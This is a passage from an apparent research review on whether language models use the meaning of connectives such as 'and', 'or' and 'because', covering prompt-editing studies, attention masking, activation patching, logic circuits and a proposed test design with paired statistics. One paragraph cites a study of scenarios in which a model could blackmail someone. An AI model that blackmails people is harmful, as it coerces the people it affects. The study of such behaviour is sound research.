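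The label "instantiation" may also be misleading. Park and Lei describe the experiment as replacing single tokens, and "including" is the only single word they list in that class. If they replaced only single tokens, the most successful repair changed "therefore" to "including", which produces a broken sentence rather than an illustration. But the paper also describes ways of detecting longer phrases, so they may have used "for example" instead.

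All of these repairs come from one model, Gemma-3-4b-it. Causal words are not a bad sign in general. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model gave "therefore" an average probability of 4.1% at the start of a paragraph in chains that ended correctly, and 1.6% in chains that ended wrongly. For "wait", the averages were 15.4% in correct chains and 25.8% in wrong ones. These are only correlations, but they fit a simple explanation of the repairs, which is that a model writes "therefore" when it is about to conclude, so in a wrong chain this is one of the last places where any interruption could still help.

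### Three ways to choose better connectives

Park and Lei also tried to improve the choice of connective, in three ways:

- *Steering* adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state at connectives. They calculated the pattern from examples, as the average direction that makes the reference connective more likely.
- *Branching* applies when the model's first choice is a connective and another connective is among its top 20 candidates. A program continues the text for 20 tokens after each of these connectives, then keeps the continuation in which the model is most confident.
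- *Preference training* adjusts the model's weights. Park and Lei collected puzzles where one connective led to the right answer and another to a wrong one, and trained the model to prefer the first at that point.

The experiment covered four models and five sets of logic problems. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with always taking the most probable word.

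| Method | The two 4B models | Gemma-3-12b-it | Phi-4-reasoning-plus, without BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Branching | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Preference training | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.7 |

The gains are small and mostly limited to the smallest models. Gemma-3-4b-it's best result was a rise from 38.8% to 42.0% on ZebraLogic with branching, or 16 more puzzles out of 500. Branching lowered Gemma-3-12b-it's score on all five sets.

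I left BIG-Bench Hard out of the last column because something else seems to have gone wrong there.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 70.2% on that set when it always took its most probable word, and between 86.4% and 92.5% with the three methods. But it also reached 91.3% with beam search, a standard technique that keeps several candidate continuations and does not treat connectives specially. Such a large gain from beam search suggests that the 70.2% reflects some general failure, such as unfinished answers.

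Sampling five full solutions and taking the most common answer helped the two 4B models more, by 1.3 and 2.3 points, but it took about three to four times as much computation as a single solution, while branching added at most a fifth. The branching methods may therefore be worth using because they add little computation. But they are weak evidence about whether models follow a connective's meaning, because branching selects for the model's confidence in what comes next without checking whether the connective fits the argument.

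Preference training made Gemma-3-4b-it more certain at connectives, which Park and Lei consider a benefit. Wang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Qwen3-8B's math scores fell when they made its choices less random at its most uncertain points, and rose when they made those choices moderately more random. Both results can be right, because preference training favors connectives that led to right answers, while reducing randomness favors whatever the model was already most likely to choose.

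### What edits to a model's own text can show

Park and Lei generated only one continuation of each edited chain. A model that is nearly undecided may switch from a right answer to a wrong one after almost any edit, and a single continuation can't show how close to undecided it was. von Recum and colleagues sampled eight continuations after each edit and counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five were right. They tested nine open reasoning models, including Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with edits as drastic as a wrong step or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models recovered in most cases, on logic problems from BIG-Bench Hard as well as in math and science, and larger models generally recovered more often. von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved without edits, which excludes many of the borderline cases that Park and Lei's figures include. Even so, the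 failure rate of 41.1% is probably a poor guide to how often larger reasoning models would fail.

In their study, paraphrasing the reasoning so far lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although the paraphrase was meant to preserve the meaning. It removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", and the models then expressed less doubt themselves. Style can therefore affect an answer even when the logic stays the same. This is another reason not to attribute every changed answer to a changed logical relation.

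An inserted word may also have less influence than one the model would have chosen. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences that discouraged blackmail changed the model's decisions little, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. A random connective is usually a word the model would not have written there, so replacing connectives at random could understate the influence of their meaning and also disturb the reasoning in other ways.

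Comparison with a neutral word would help measure that disturbance. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) inserted "Wait," after correct steps and compared it with "Next,", which should give a model no reason to reconsider. They found more revisions after "Wait," when a language model acted as judge, but no difference when they automatically counted changed values. Neither measure held up well when they checked it, and they call the test inconclusive. The comparison is still useful, and Park and Lei have no equivalent.

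Replacing a connective in a model's own reasoning shows that the word can affect the reasoning that follows, but shows much less about how the model reads a connective in a prompt. The model has to build its next step on the word in its own chain, whereas it can often solve the query without using the connectives in the demonstrations. So Park and Lei's results don't conflict with the steady accuracy of Yan and colleagues' largest models.

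If replacing a connective makes the model's answer wrong, the model may have followed the new connective's meaning, or the unexpected word may have disrupted its reasoning. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to work out in advance which wrong answer the new connective implies, then count how often the model gives that answer.

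## What measurements inside the model show about structural words

Besides scoring a model's answers, researchers can trace inside the model whether information about a connective reaches the answer. This requires access to the model's internal states, so the studies use open models or small ones trained for the purpose, all with at most 33 billion parameters. Most of the studies cover structural words in general, which include "the", commas and labels such as "Answer:" as well as connectives.

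### Attention, masking and patching

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Attention is the step that adds information from earlier tokens to a token's list. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 100%. A high weight on AND shows where a head gets its information, but not whether that information affects the answer.

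Masking sets the attention weights on chosen tokens to zero, so that later tokens can't attend to them. If an experimenter masks AND only from the query, the query may still get information about it through the words that follow AND in the demonstration.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model answers "No" to the alarm query with AND and "Yes" with OR. The experimenter saves the state at one layer and token from the OR run, inserts it at the same place in the AND run, and checks how far the answer moves towards "Yes":

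effect = (patched − original) / (other − original)

Each term is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". If that difference is −4 with AND, +4 with OR and +2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. The effect is near 1 when the copied state carries nearly everything that separates the two answers, and near 0 when it carries almost none of it.

### Hiding parts of the demonstrations

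Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, used masking to find out which words in a demonstration the query depends on. They gave models four demonstrations of a classification task, such as sorting news articles by topic, and divided the tokens into three groups. Template tokens are fixed markers, such as "Article:" and "Answer:". Stopwords are punctuation marks and common words such as "the" and "of". Content tokens are everything else in the articles. The model processed the whole prompt, but the researchers blocked the query from attending to one of the groups. The query could always attend to the demonstrations' correct labels.

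The table shows average accuracy over six datasets, and the change in percentage points when each group was hidden.

| Model | Everything visible | Content hidden | Stopwords hidden | Template hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7% | −3.8 | −2.5 | −32.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6% | −1.3 | −2.9 | −33.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2% | −0.6 | −0.8 | −22.8 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | −1.5 | −4.3 | −32.7 |

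The query barely needed direct access to the articles, which make up most of the text, but the articles still mattered. Llama 33B scored 80.1% when Bai and colleagues only hid the content words, and 70.4% when they deleted them. The template tokens and stopwords had evidently picked up information from the content around them.

The large drops in the last column are partly due to trouble with the answer format. With the template hidden, Llama 2 7B got 0.9% of the news articles right, probably because it had stopped naming topics. Guessing among the four topics would give 25%, and the model scored 50.2% with no demonstrations. Deleting the template brought every model to 0%, but that edit also removed "Answer:" from the query, and accuracy recovered once "Answer:" was restored. The newer Gemma 3 4B depended much less on the template, averaging 81.4% on three of the datasets with the template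 hidden and 85.6% with the content hidden.

This experiment tests connectives only incidentally. For each dataset, the stopwords were words and punctuation from the task's instruction. "And" is therefore a stopword in four datasets and "or" in the other two, where "and" counts as content. "Because" is not a stopword in any of them. Bai and colleagues always hid connectives together with commas, "the" and line breaks, and line breaks alone mattered a good deal. Connectives also matter little in most of the tasks, since an article about the Yankees is about sport whether it contains "and" or "or". Two datasets ask whether one statement follows from another, which is closer to logic. Hiding the stopwords there lowered Llama 33B's scores by 8 and 9 points, but Mistral 7B gained 2 points on one and lost 3 on the other.

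In Yan and colleagues' prompts, the bracketed [AND] and [BECAUSE] behave more like template tokens, because they recur in fixed places and separate the parts of each demonstration. Bai and colleagues tested template tokens in another experiment by replacing labels such as "Article:" with random letters, using either the same string throughout the prompt or a new one each time. Llama 13B's score fell from 70.4% to 49.3% with a repeated string and to 24.3% with changing ones. For Llama 33B, the scores were 81.6%, 68.2% and 64.2%. The random strings occupied the same positions as the labels, so these models needed more than some token in the right place. It also seems to matter whether APPLE replaces every AND or a different fruit appears in each slot, although a bracketed connective is less important to the format than "Answer:" is.

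### Masking a word and deleting it

Hiding a word leaves its place in the sentence, while deleting it removes the place too. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, compared the two on 116 English function words, including "and", "or", "but", "if" and "because" as well as "the", "of" and "is". They trained small models (GPT-2 Small) from scratch on Wikipedia and tested their grammar with pairs of sentences, such as "Brian thought that Rebecca was criticizing him" and the ungrammatical version ending in "himself". The model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and guessing would score 50%.

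Deleting the function words from the test sentences lowered accuracy more than masking them did, so the models got some benefit from a sign that a function word was there, even when the word itself was hidden. Masking also lowered accuracy for the models trained on ordinary English, which suggests that the word's identity mattered too, but the effects of masking varied more between training runs. In one of the altered languages, masking caused the largest average drop of all, but the drop wasn't statistically significant.

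The comparison has a weakness, which is that a model trained on ordinary English has hardly ever seen a sentence without function words. Deletion may hurt because the input is strange as well as because information is missing. Another part of the study avoids this problem by making the same change to the training text and the test sentences:

| Training and test text | Example | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
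| Ordinary English | Brian thought that Rebecca was criticizing him | 72.7% |
| Function words in the right places, but chosen at random | Brian thought since Rebecca until criticizing him | 67.0% |
| No function words | Brian thought Rebecca criticizing him | 60.7% |

By this measure, having *some* function word in the right place adds 6.3 points, and having the right one adds another 5.7. The split is rough because the randomized language is also harder to learn, but it suggests that position and identity help by similar amounts.

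They help with grammar, though. Yang, Getz and Wilcox left out the test items that depend on the choice of a function word, so no item tests whether a model can tell "and" from "or". A model could use both words to find where a phrase begins without being able to draw the right inference from either.

On a different measure, function words seem to matter little. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, deleted words from earlier text and measured how well a model predicted later words. They trained a new model for each kind of deletion, so that unfamiliar input couldn't explain the losses. Removing function words had very little effect, and even removing everything except nouns lost less than 15% of the useful information. But they left the most recent text before each prediction intact, and few words in a Wikipedia article depend on whether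 a sentence several paragraphs earlier said "and" or "or". An average over all words would hide the few cases where the connective determines what comes next.

### Can a model learn from text that AND is not OR?

AND and OR appear in the same grammatical positions, so a model trained only on text might not learn to tell them apart. Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *AND does not mean OR*, using an artificial language of logical formulas with five interchangeable symbols each for AND, OR and NOT. If a model learned what the symbols mean, it should represent the five ANDs similarly to one another and differently from the five ORs.

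They trained small models on four collections of 100,000 formulas each:

- formulas that follow the grammar, with no other restriction
- formulas that could be true in some situation
- the shortest formulas that are true in two chosen situations and false in two others
- formulas that could be true, each followed by the truth values of its letters

No learner could tell AND from OR in the first collection, because nothing in the text distinguishes them. The second contains a faint clue, since "P or not P" can appear in it but "P and not P", which can't be true, never does. The fourth almost states the truth tables.

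To check the result, Traylor and colleagues took one symbol for each operator as a reference and matched every other symbol to the reference it most resembled. NOT attaches to one statement, while AND and OR join two, so grammar alone is enough to identify NOT, and nearly all the models did. A model that identified every NOT and guessed between AND and OR would score about 67%, which is a better baseline than the 33% expected from guessing among all three. Only one of the four models separated AND from OR completely, and only when trained on the formulas with truth values attached.

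This is weak evidence about current models. The largest of the four models had about 545,000 parameters, while those in the studies below have billions. Ordinary English also contains clues that the formulas lack, such as "both" before "and" or "either" before "or". Traylor and colleagues examined only the list of numbers that each symbol starts with, before any layer has used the context. They acknowledge that a model could make the distinction in a later layer.

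Finding a clear distinction inside a model would not show that the model uses it. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of causal reasoning, a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states) identified the direction of cause and effect with at least 94% accuracy. Yet Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the wrong answer to 42 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers went against common sense. When the models chose between A and B instead, they were nearly always right, so whether the information affected the answer depended on the question's format. A probe for AND and OR could mislead in the same way, so the more useful experiments change an internal state and record what happens to the answer.

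### A circuit for "A or B implies C"

*A Implies B* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) measures what happens inside a model as it solves short logic problems. One rule is that A or B implies C, and another is that D implies E. The facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true. When asked about C, the model should begin its proof with A, the fact that makes C true, and when asked about E, it should begin with D. Hong and colleagues studied the model just before it writes this first letter, when it has to have found the right rule and fact without writing anything down.

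Mistral-7B got 96% of the questions about the single-condition rule right, but only 70% of those about the OR rule. The gap may come from an extra step in the OR questions rather than from difficulty with OR itself. In the test questions, D was always true, so a model that found the right rule could just write D. For the OR rule, it also had to choose between A and B.

To find the parts of the model responsible, Hong and colleagues changed the question from C to E and patched one attention head at a time. In Mistral-7B, they identified 14 heads out of 1,024, which fall into four groups. They then tested whether these heads were enough. They held all the other heads at their states from the question about E, let only the 14 run normally on the question about C, and measured the preference for the correct first letter. On their scale, 1 is the model's normal preference, and −1 is an equally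 strong preference for the answer to the other question. The 14 heads together scored 0.98, and 13 similar heads in Gemma-2-9B scored 0.94. Without any one of the groups, most of the effect disappeared:

| Group left out | What its heads do | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | find the rule that the question is about | −1.02 | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | pass this on to the place where the answer begins | −0.99 | −0.40 |
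| Fact-processing | pick out the relevant facts | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Decision | focus on the letter to write | −0.89 | −1.11 |

This is good evidence that the heads help produce the answer, but it doesn't show how the models handle OR, because the more complex rule contained "or" in every problem given to these two models. A head that responded to the word would have been in the same state whether the question was about C or E, so patching it would have changed nothing, and the search would have missed it. The score of 0.98 has the same limitation. The frozen part of the model had also processed a prompt containing "or", so anything it had computed about that word was still available to the 14 heads. The models could also have solved these problems by looking for a true fact, without distinguishing OR from AND.

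### Heads that respond to the operator

Hong and colleagues varied the operator only for the largest model, Gemma-2-27B. They always made one of A and B true and the other false, because AND and OR give different results only in that case. With "or", the proof should begin with the true fact, which is enough to establish C. With "and", it should begin with the false one, which prevents the rule from applying. They then changed only the operator and patched the heads.

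Two heads in the same layer attended to "and" or "or" in the relevant rule as well as to the facts. Copying in their output from the prompt with the other operator pushed the model towards the other answer. They also had the strongest direct influence on the decision heads. Two heads in earlier layers also attended to the operator and seemed to pass information to the first two.

This is the clearest internal evidence on AND and OR against the position hypothesis, under which changing the word would not change what these heads pass on. However, the analysis is less thorough than for the smaller models. Hong and colleagues had a limited computing budget, illustrated the heads' attention with examples instead of averages, and reported no test of whether the heads they found were sufficient. They also suggest that Gemma-2-9B lacks such heads or makes little use of them, but they studied that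 smaller model only on problems with "or", so the comparison isn't fair.

In a later study, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) patched individual tokens in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using problems that cover 11 rules of logic. Patching the operator had a negligible effect, which might seem to contradict the previous finding. The tokens that mattered were mostly at the end of a fact, a formula or the question, where information seems to collect, much as it did in Bai and colleagues' template tokens.

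But the prompts in each of Chen and colleagues' pairs contained the same operators and differed only in a fact. For example, B was false in one and true in the other, while the formula stayed "not A or not B". Patching the operator therefore tests whether information about B passes through the word "or", which it apparently doesn't, but can't show whether the model uses the word itself. When the formula came before the facts, the two states at the operator were identical, because a model processes text from left to right and had not yet reached the fact that differed. To measure the operator's effect, Chen and colleagues would have had to vary it, as Hong and colleagues did.

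Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, also looked at what happens inside models when a sentence repeats "or". Listing France twice sounds redundant, but it becomes acceptable if the first mention concerns philosophy programs and the second mathematics programs. They found this pattern in both people and language models. They asked when a repeated option sounds natural, which is a different question from what a model concludes from "or".

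Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, came closer to that question by testing "so" and "yet". They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B to fill in "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning". A model could do well on such sentences by always answering "able" after "so" and "unable" after "yet", so they also wrote sentences in which that rule fails. For example, if the first clause says that someone breaks rules, the right answer about joining the team is "unable" after "so" and "able" after "yet". Adding "not" to the first clause reverses the answers again. With no worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA achieved an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80, where 1 is perfect. LLaMA, at least, must usually have combined the connective with what came before it.

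Copying the state at "so" into a sentence with "yet", or the reverse, flipped the answer when done in the early to middle layers. In later layers, this had little effect, while copying the state at the last token of the prompt had a larger one. The models seem to extract the relation from the connective early on and then pass the result to the position where they produce the answer. The flip in the very first layers is unsurprising, since replacing a word's entire state there is almost the same as replacing the word. The layer where the effect stops is more informative, because it shows when the rest of the model no longer depends on the state at the connective.

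The test set had only 30 sentences in a single format. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats the general caution that patching shows that a state contributes to the answer in a particular set-up, but doesn't fully explain how the model reaches it. This caution applies both here and to Hong and colleagues' circuit. "So", "yet", "and" and "or" kept their ordinary meanings throughout these experiments, so the results fit both the association hypothesis and the meaning hypothesis. Nobody in these studies checked whether Gemma-2-27B's operator heads would still treat "or" as OR after a prompt had defined it as AND.

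## How the experiments differ, and how to design a test that separates meaning from position

An experiment can test a hypothesis only if some possible result would count against that hypothesis. The last column of this table lists the hypotheses that each experiment's results could have contradicted, whether or not they did.

| Experiment | What changed | Did the right answer change? | What the researchers scored | Hypothesis at risk |
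|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, new words | connectives in the demonstrations | no | final answers | position, if accuracy fell |
| Yan and colleagues, new definitions | definitions of AND and OR, after the demonstrations | no | which word the model wrote | meaning, but only weakly |
| Wang, Min and colleagues | whole arguments in the demonstrations | no | final answers, and some of the reasoning | position, if accuracy fell |
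| Hobbhahn and Lieberum | order of sentences in the demonstrations, the query or both | no, but its place did | the sentence or name the model gave | position, as copying from a fixed place |
| Brubaker and colleagues | connective in the query | yes | choice between two conclusions | position |
| Thimmaiah and colleagues | rules for the operators | perhaps not, but the old meanings gave a wrong answer | final values, rules and full traces | position and association |
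| Marinov and colleagues | rules for the operators | no, but the old meanings hid a division by zero | whether and why a program stops | position and, for division by zero, association |
| Bao and colleagues | the reading of NOT that the prompt names | yes, in programs with loops | final answers | position and association |
| Thatikonda and colleagues, label-preserving | operator in the query | no | accuracy and flip rate | none |
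| Thatikonda and colleagues, label-altering | operator in the query | yes | accuracy and retention rate | position |
| Junias and Pacheco | operator in the answer options | yes | choice among four options | position |
| *Where Reasoning Breaks* | connective in the model's own reasoning | no | final answers | none clearly |
| *A Implies B* | operator in the query, and internal states | yes | preferred first letter of the proof | position |

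Many of these experiments tested only whether models follow position. Separating association from meaning requires giving an operator a meaning in the prompt that conflicts with its usual one, and scoring the conclusions. Only the three experiments on programs did both. None of the experiments varied the connective independently in the demonstrations and the query. A test can do all of this with short invented problems about alarms and doors.

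### Problems whose answers depend on the connective

Each problem should have one right answer with AND and another with OR. The alarm rule does if exactly one of its conditions is true. But if every problem were like that, AND would always go with "No" and OR with "Yes", and a model could learn this pairing without applying either word. A plain statement containing the connective reverses the pairing:

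| Problem | With AND | With OR |
|---|---|---|
| If the alarm is on ___ the door is open, the light is red. The alarm is on. The door is closed. Does it follow that the light is red? | No | Yes |
| The alarm is on ___ the door is open. Does it follow that the door is open? | Yes | No |

A solver can verify the answers by going through every combination of true and false for the alarm, the door and the light, discarding those the premises rule out, and checking whether the conclusion is true in all the rest. It's worth running the solver again with exclusive OR, because everyday "or" can be inclusive or exclusive. The answers in the table are the same in either sense. The answers differ when the rule uses OR and both conditions are true, so the experimenter should drop such problems or report them separately. Rules with two false conditions avoid this ambiguity and are useful as label-preserving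 cases.

The AND and OR versions of a problem form a small contrast set. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of inputs close to an original one, each with its own right answer, and counts a model as consistent only if it gets every member right. This is stricter than ordinary accuracy, because a model that always answered "No" would get half of the problems above right but never both versions of the same problem.

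Problems with BECAUSE can instead take their answers from inferences about invented names, as in Brubaker and colleagues' study.

### Varying the demonstrations and the query separately

Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning*, replaced people's names in the demonstrations, the query, or both, without changing the right answer. On one task they examined closely, the choice of name made the least difference when it changed only in the demonstrations. If connectives behave like names, experiments that edit only the demonstrations will underestimate a model's sensitivity to them.

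The same scheme works for connectives, with one addition. Some prompts should use AND and OR in the demonstrations with their meanings exchanged, so that the answers fit "at least one" where a rule has AND and "both" where it has OR. For the alarm rule with one true condition, the hypotheses then predict:

| Demonstrations | Query | Position | Association | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only, usual meaning | OR | No | Yes | Yes |
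| OR only, usual meaning | AND | Yes | No | No |
| AND and OR, meanings exchanged | AND | same answer as with OR | No | Yes |
| AND and OR, meanings exchanged | OR | same answer as with AND | Yes | No |

The prompts with exchanged meanings are the most informative, because they separate all three hypotheses. The demonstrations need to show both connectives in their new senses. If every demonstration used OR to mean "both", a model that had learned this meaning and a model that only copied the demonstrations' answers would both answer "No".

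Invented words can show whether a model infers meanings from examples. Suppose BLICK stands for AND and DAX for OR in every demonstration. A model that relabels should answer "No" to the alarm rule with BLICK and "Yes" with DAX. In a control version, the experimenter shuffles the two words among the demonstrations so that each stands for AND half the time. The same words fill the same places, but a reader can't learn what either one means. If answers depend on the word in the consistent version but not in the shuffled one, the model has relabelled. The difference should also grow with more demonstrations.

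Replacing each AND with a different random word would be a weaker control, because a reader might conclude that *any* odd word in that place means "and".

Goodarzi and colleagues put the same name into every demonstration, which made it unusually frequent in the prompt. They therefore compared the best and worst names with the median one as well as with the original text. An experiment on connectives could likewise use a few dozen pairs of invented words and report the median.

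### What to put in the connective's place

A single kind of edit to the query can't show why an answer changed. The alarm rule, with the alarm on and the door closed, allows at least seven:

| Edit | Start of the rule | Right answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | If the alarm is on AND ALSO the door is open | No | the effect of rewording |
| Different connective | If the alarm is on OR the door is open | Yes | response to a familiar meaning |
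| Invented word with the definition "at least one of the two" | If the alarm is on BLICK the door is open | Yes | use of a definition when no old meaning interferes |
| AND with the definition "at least one of the two" | If the alarm is on AND the door is open | Yes | use of a definition against an old meaning |
| Non-sequitur word | If the alarm is on APPLE the door is open | unsettled | the effect of a strange word |
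| Deletion | If the alarm is on, the door is open | unsettled | whether anything needs to fill the place |
| Another word nearby | If the alarm is on AND the gate is open ("gate" throughout) | No | the effect of changing a word that isn't a connective |

When AND is replaced with APPLE or deleted, the experimenter can only record how often the answers differ from those to the original prompt. A fair comparison for the APPLE replacement is to add an equally strange word that leaves the rule intact, such as by writing "the APPLE door" wherever the prompt mentions the door. If both edits change 8% of the answers, the model is reacting to the strange word, not to the missing AND. The experimenter also needs to check the synonyms by hand, because connectives of the same class, as in *Where Reasoning Breaks*, can have opposite meanings.

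Definitions need a control too, because adding text can by itself lower accuracy. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested models without any rules, since the models had already learned how such programs normally work. Adding the K rules with every symbol in its *usual* meaning lowered Qwen2.5-Inst 32B's score from 50% to 29%. Every prompt should therefore contain a definition of about the same length, and the unedited prompts should define AND in its ordinary sense. GPT-5-mini scored 100% without rules and 99% with the standard ones, so its 99% doesn't show that it used the rules.

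### Checking that the model can do the task

A model that fails on a redefined AND may have misread the definition. The experimenter can check this in a separate prompt by asking the model what the redefined AND means, with "both", "at least one" and "exactly one" as options. Thimmaiah and colleagues ran a similar check on their rules. The model should also be able to solve the unedited problem, since otherwise a wrong answer after the edit is weak evidence of the edit's effect.

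Keeping only the problems that a model gets right introduces a bias, however. If a model answers a problem correctly 60% of the time, it can pass the check and still have a 40% chance of failing the *same unedited problem* on the next attempt. An experimenter who attributed all later failures to the edit would find an effect even if the edit did nothing. The experimenter can avoid this bias by running the unedited problem a second time and using only that run as the baseline.

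### Scoring the relation as well as the answer

Yes-or-no answers are easy to score but contain little information, so the experimenter should also ask which conditions had to hold for the rule to apply. If the alarm rule uses AND, a model that replies "both" but concludes that the light is red has read the connective correctly and made a mistake afterwards. A model that replies "at least one" and concludes "No" has misread the connective and reached the right answer by luck.

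It is not obvious when to ask the model to explain the rule. Asking before the problem draws attention to the connective, but asking afterwards may lead the model to fit its explanation to the answer it has already given. Asking in a separate conversation avoids both effects, though the model may read the rule differently the second time. Since the questions take little effort to add, an experimenter could ask afterwards in half of the conversations and separately for the other half. In either case, the experimenter should score the relation the model describes. Yan and colleagues' test of new definitions was weak because it scored whether the model wrote the word AND.

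Wrong answers are informative if a hypothesis predicts which wrong answer to expect. Bao and colleagues calculated the share of each model's errors that matched the answer it gave when the prompt named no reading of NOT: 69% for Llama3-8B, 55% for Qwen2.5-coder and 47% for DeepSeek-R1. If errors were split evenly between the two wrong options, at most half would match. Only Llama3-8B's share is clearly above half, and a general preference for "yes" could also explain that. These figures would be easier to interpret if the problems had more options.

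Scoring programs can make a model look more sensitive to prompt wording than it is. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They found that much of the variation between templates came from rigid scoring, such as rejecting a correct answer in unexpected words. A program that accepts "No" but not "It doesn't follow" could record a different answer when the model had changed only its wording.

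### A worked example with 200 problems

Suppose an experimenter writes 200 problems with AND, half of each type, and makes four edited versions of each. Two versions keep the original label. One replaces AND with AND ALSO, and the other replaces AND with OR but defines OR in the prompt as "both". The remaining two versions change the label. One replaces AND with OR and gives OR its usual meaning, and the other keeps AND but defines it in the prompt as "at least one".

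The first three rows below show how many problems a model would get right if it solved all the originals and always followed one hypothesis. The mixed model uses the prompt's meaning on 110 problems, the usual meaning on 50 and position on 20. It guesses on the remaining 20 and gets half right.

| Model | Original | AND ALSO | OR meaning "both" | OR, usual meaning | AND meaning "at least one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
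| Position | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Association | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Meaning | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Mixed | 190 | 190 | 140 | 170 | 120 |

The AND ALSO edit shows whether rewording matters, but it can't distinguish the hypotheses. Each of the other edits gives a different pattern of successes and failures.

An experimenter could work out what the mixed model was doing from its scores alone. The model gets 20 fewer problems right with ordinary OR, where only position predicts failure, so position accounts for those 20. It gets 50 fewer right when OR means "both", and association accounts for those. Both hypotheses predict failure when AND means "at least one", so the model should get 20 + 50 = 70 fewer right after that edit, and it does (190 − 120). If it got only 80 right in the last column, something else would have to explain the other 40 failures, such as trouble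 with definitions in general. The results for BLICK could then help, because BLICK has no old meaning to interfere.

The totals can't show whether the model always follows position on certain problems or sometimes follows it on any problem. Repeating each prompt about ten times would show which.

### Gains, losses and a paired test

Now suppose a model answers 170 of the 200 problems correctly, or 85%. After a label-preserving edit, it correctly answers 20 problems it had missed but misses 20 it had answered correctly. Its accuracy is still 85%, but the flip rate is (20 + 20) / 200, or 20%.

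Something like this seems to have happened in *Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022), an earlier version of the work on Greek letters and false sums. The paper reports Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of results agree beyond chance. For PaLM-62B on GSM8K, where Greek letters lowered the score by only 1.7 points, kappa was 0.48. If kappa was calculated from right and wrong answers, about 20% of the answers must have switched between right and wrong. The paper doesn't report how well two runs of the *same* prompt agreed, so we can't tell how many of those switches the Greek letters caused.

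A flip rate needs a baseline from running the unedited prompts twice. If 7% of answers flip between those runs and 20% flip after the connective is edited, the edit has an effect. If changing "door" to "gate" also flips 20%, the effect has little to do with the connective.

Accuracy is uncertain as well, because another 200 problems of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error describes the typical size of that difference:

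standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.025

The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval around 85% runs from about 80% to 90%. The difference between two scores from separate sets of problems has a larger standard error, about 3.6 points, so only differences of seven points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

In the proposed test, though, the model answers the same problems before and after the edit, so we can use McNemar's test, a paired test that counts only the problems whose result changed. Suppose the number of right answers falls from 170 to 158 because 18 right answers become wrong and six wrong ones become right. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to six, in either direction, would be about 2.3%, so the drop is probably real. Treating the two scores as coming from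 separate sets of problems would give a chance of about 12%.

The test result depends on both the net loss and the number of answers that changed. With 34 losses and 22 gains, the number of correct answers also falls from 170 to 158, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time if losses and gains were equally likely.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also used McNemar's test and got a p-value of 0.32 for the Greek letters. They mistakenly describe such a value as roughly the likelihood that two prompts are identical in outcome. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the prompts were equally good. A high p-value can occur because the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

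This is why claims that an edit has no effect need particular care. In the example with 20 gains and 20 losses, the net change is zero, but its 95% interval runs from a loss of about six points to a gain of about six. Narrowing that to three points either way would take about 850 problems with the same flip rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a better procedure, in which experimenters decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none, then test whether the result lies within those bounds. They also check that the method finds no difference between two samples from the same model and that it detects known effects. For connectives, experimenters could create a known effect by deleting a fact that a problem needs.

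Collecting several answers to each problem also helps detect smaller differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems. A paired comparison using one answer per problem has a standard error of about four points, so it can detect only differences of eight points or more. Averaging several answers per problem reduces the standard error to one or two points, which makes differences of two to four points detectable.

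However, different versions of one problem are not independent. Two hundred problems in five versions give 1,000 answers but only 200 separate problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for standard errors that accounts for this grouping. It is simpler to resample whole problems with all their versions, as Bao and colleagues did with their 120 programs.

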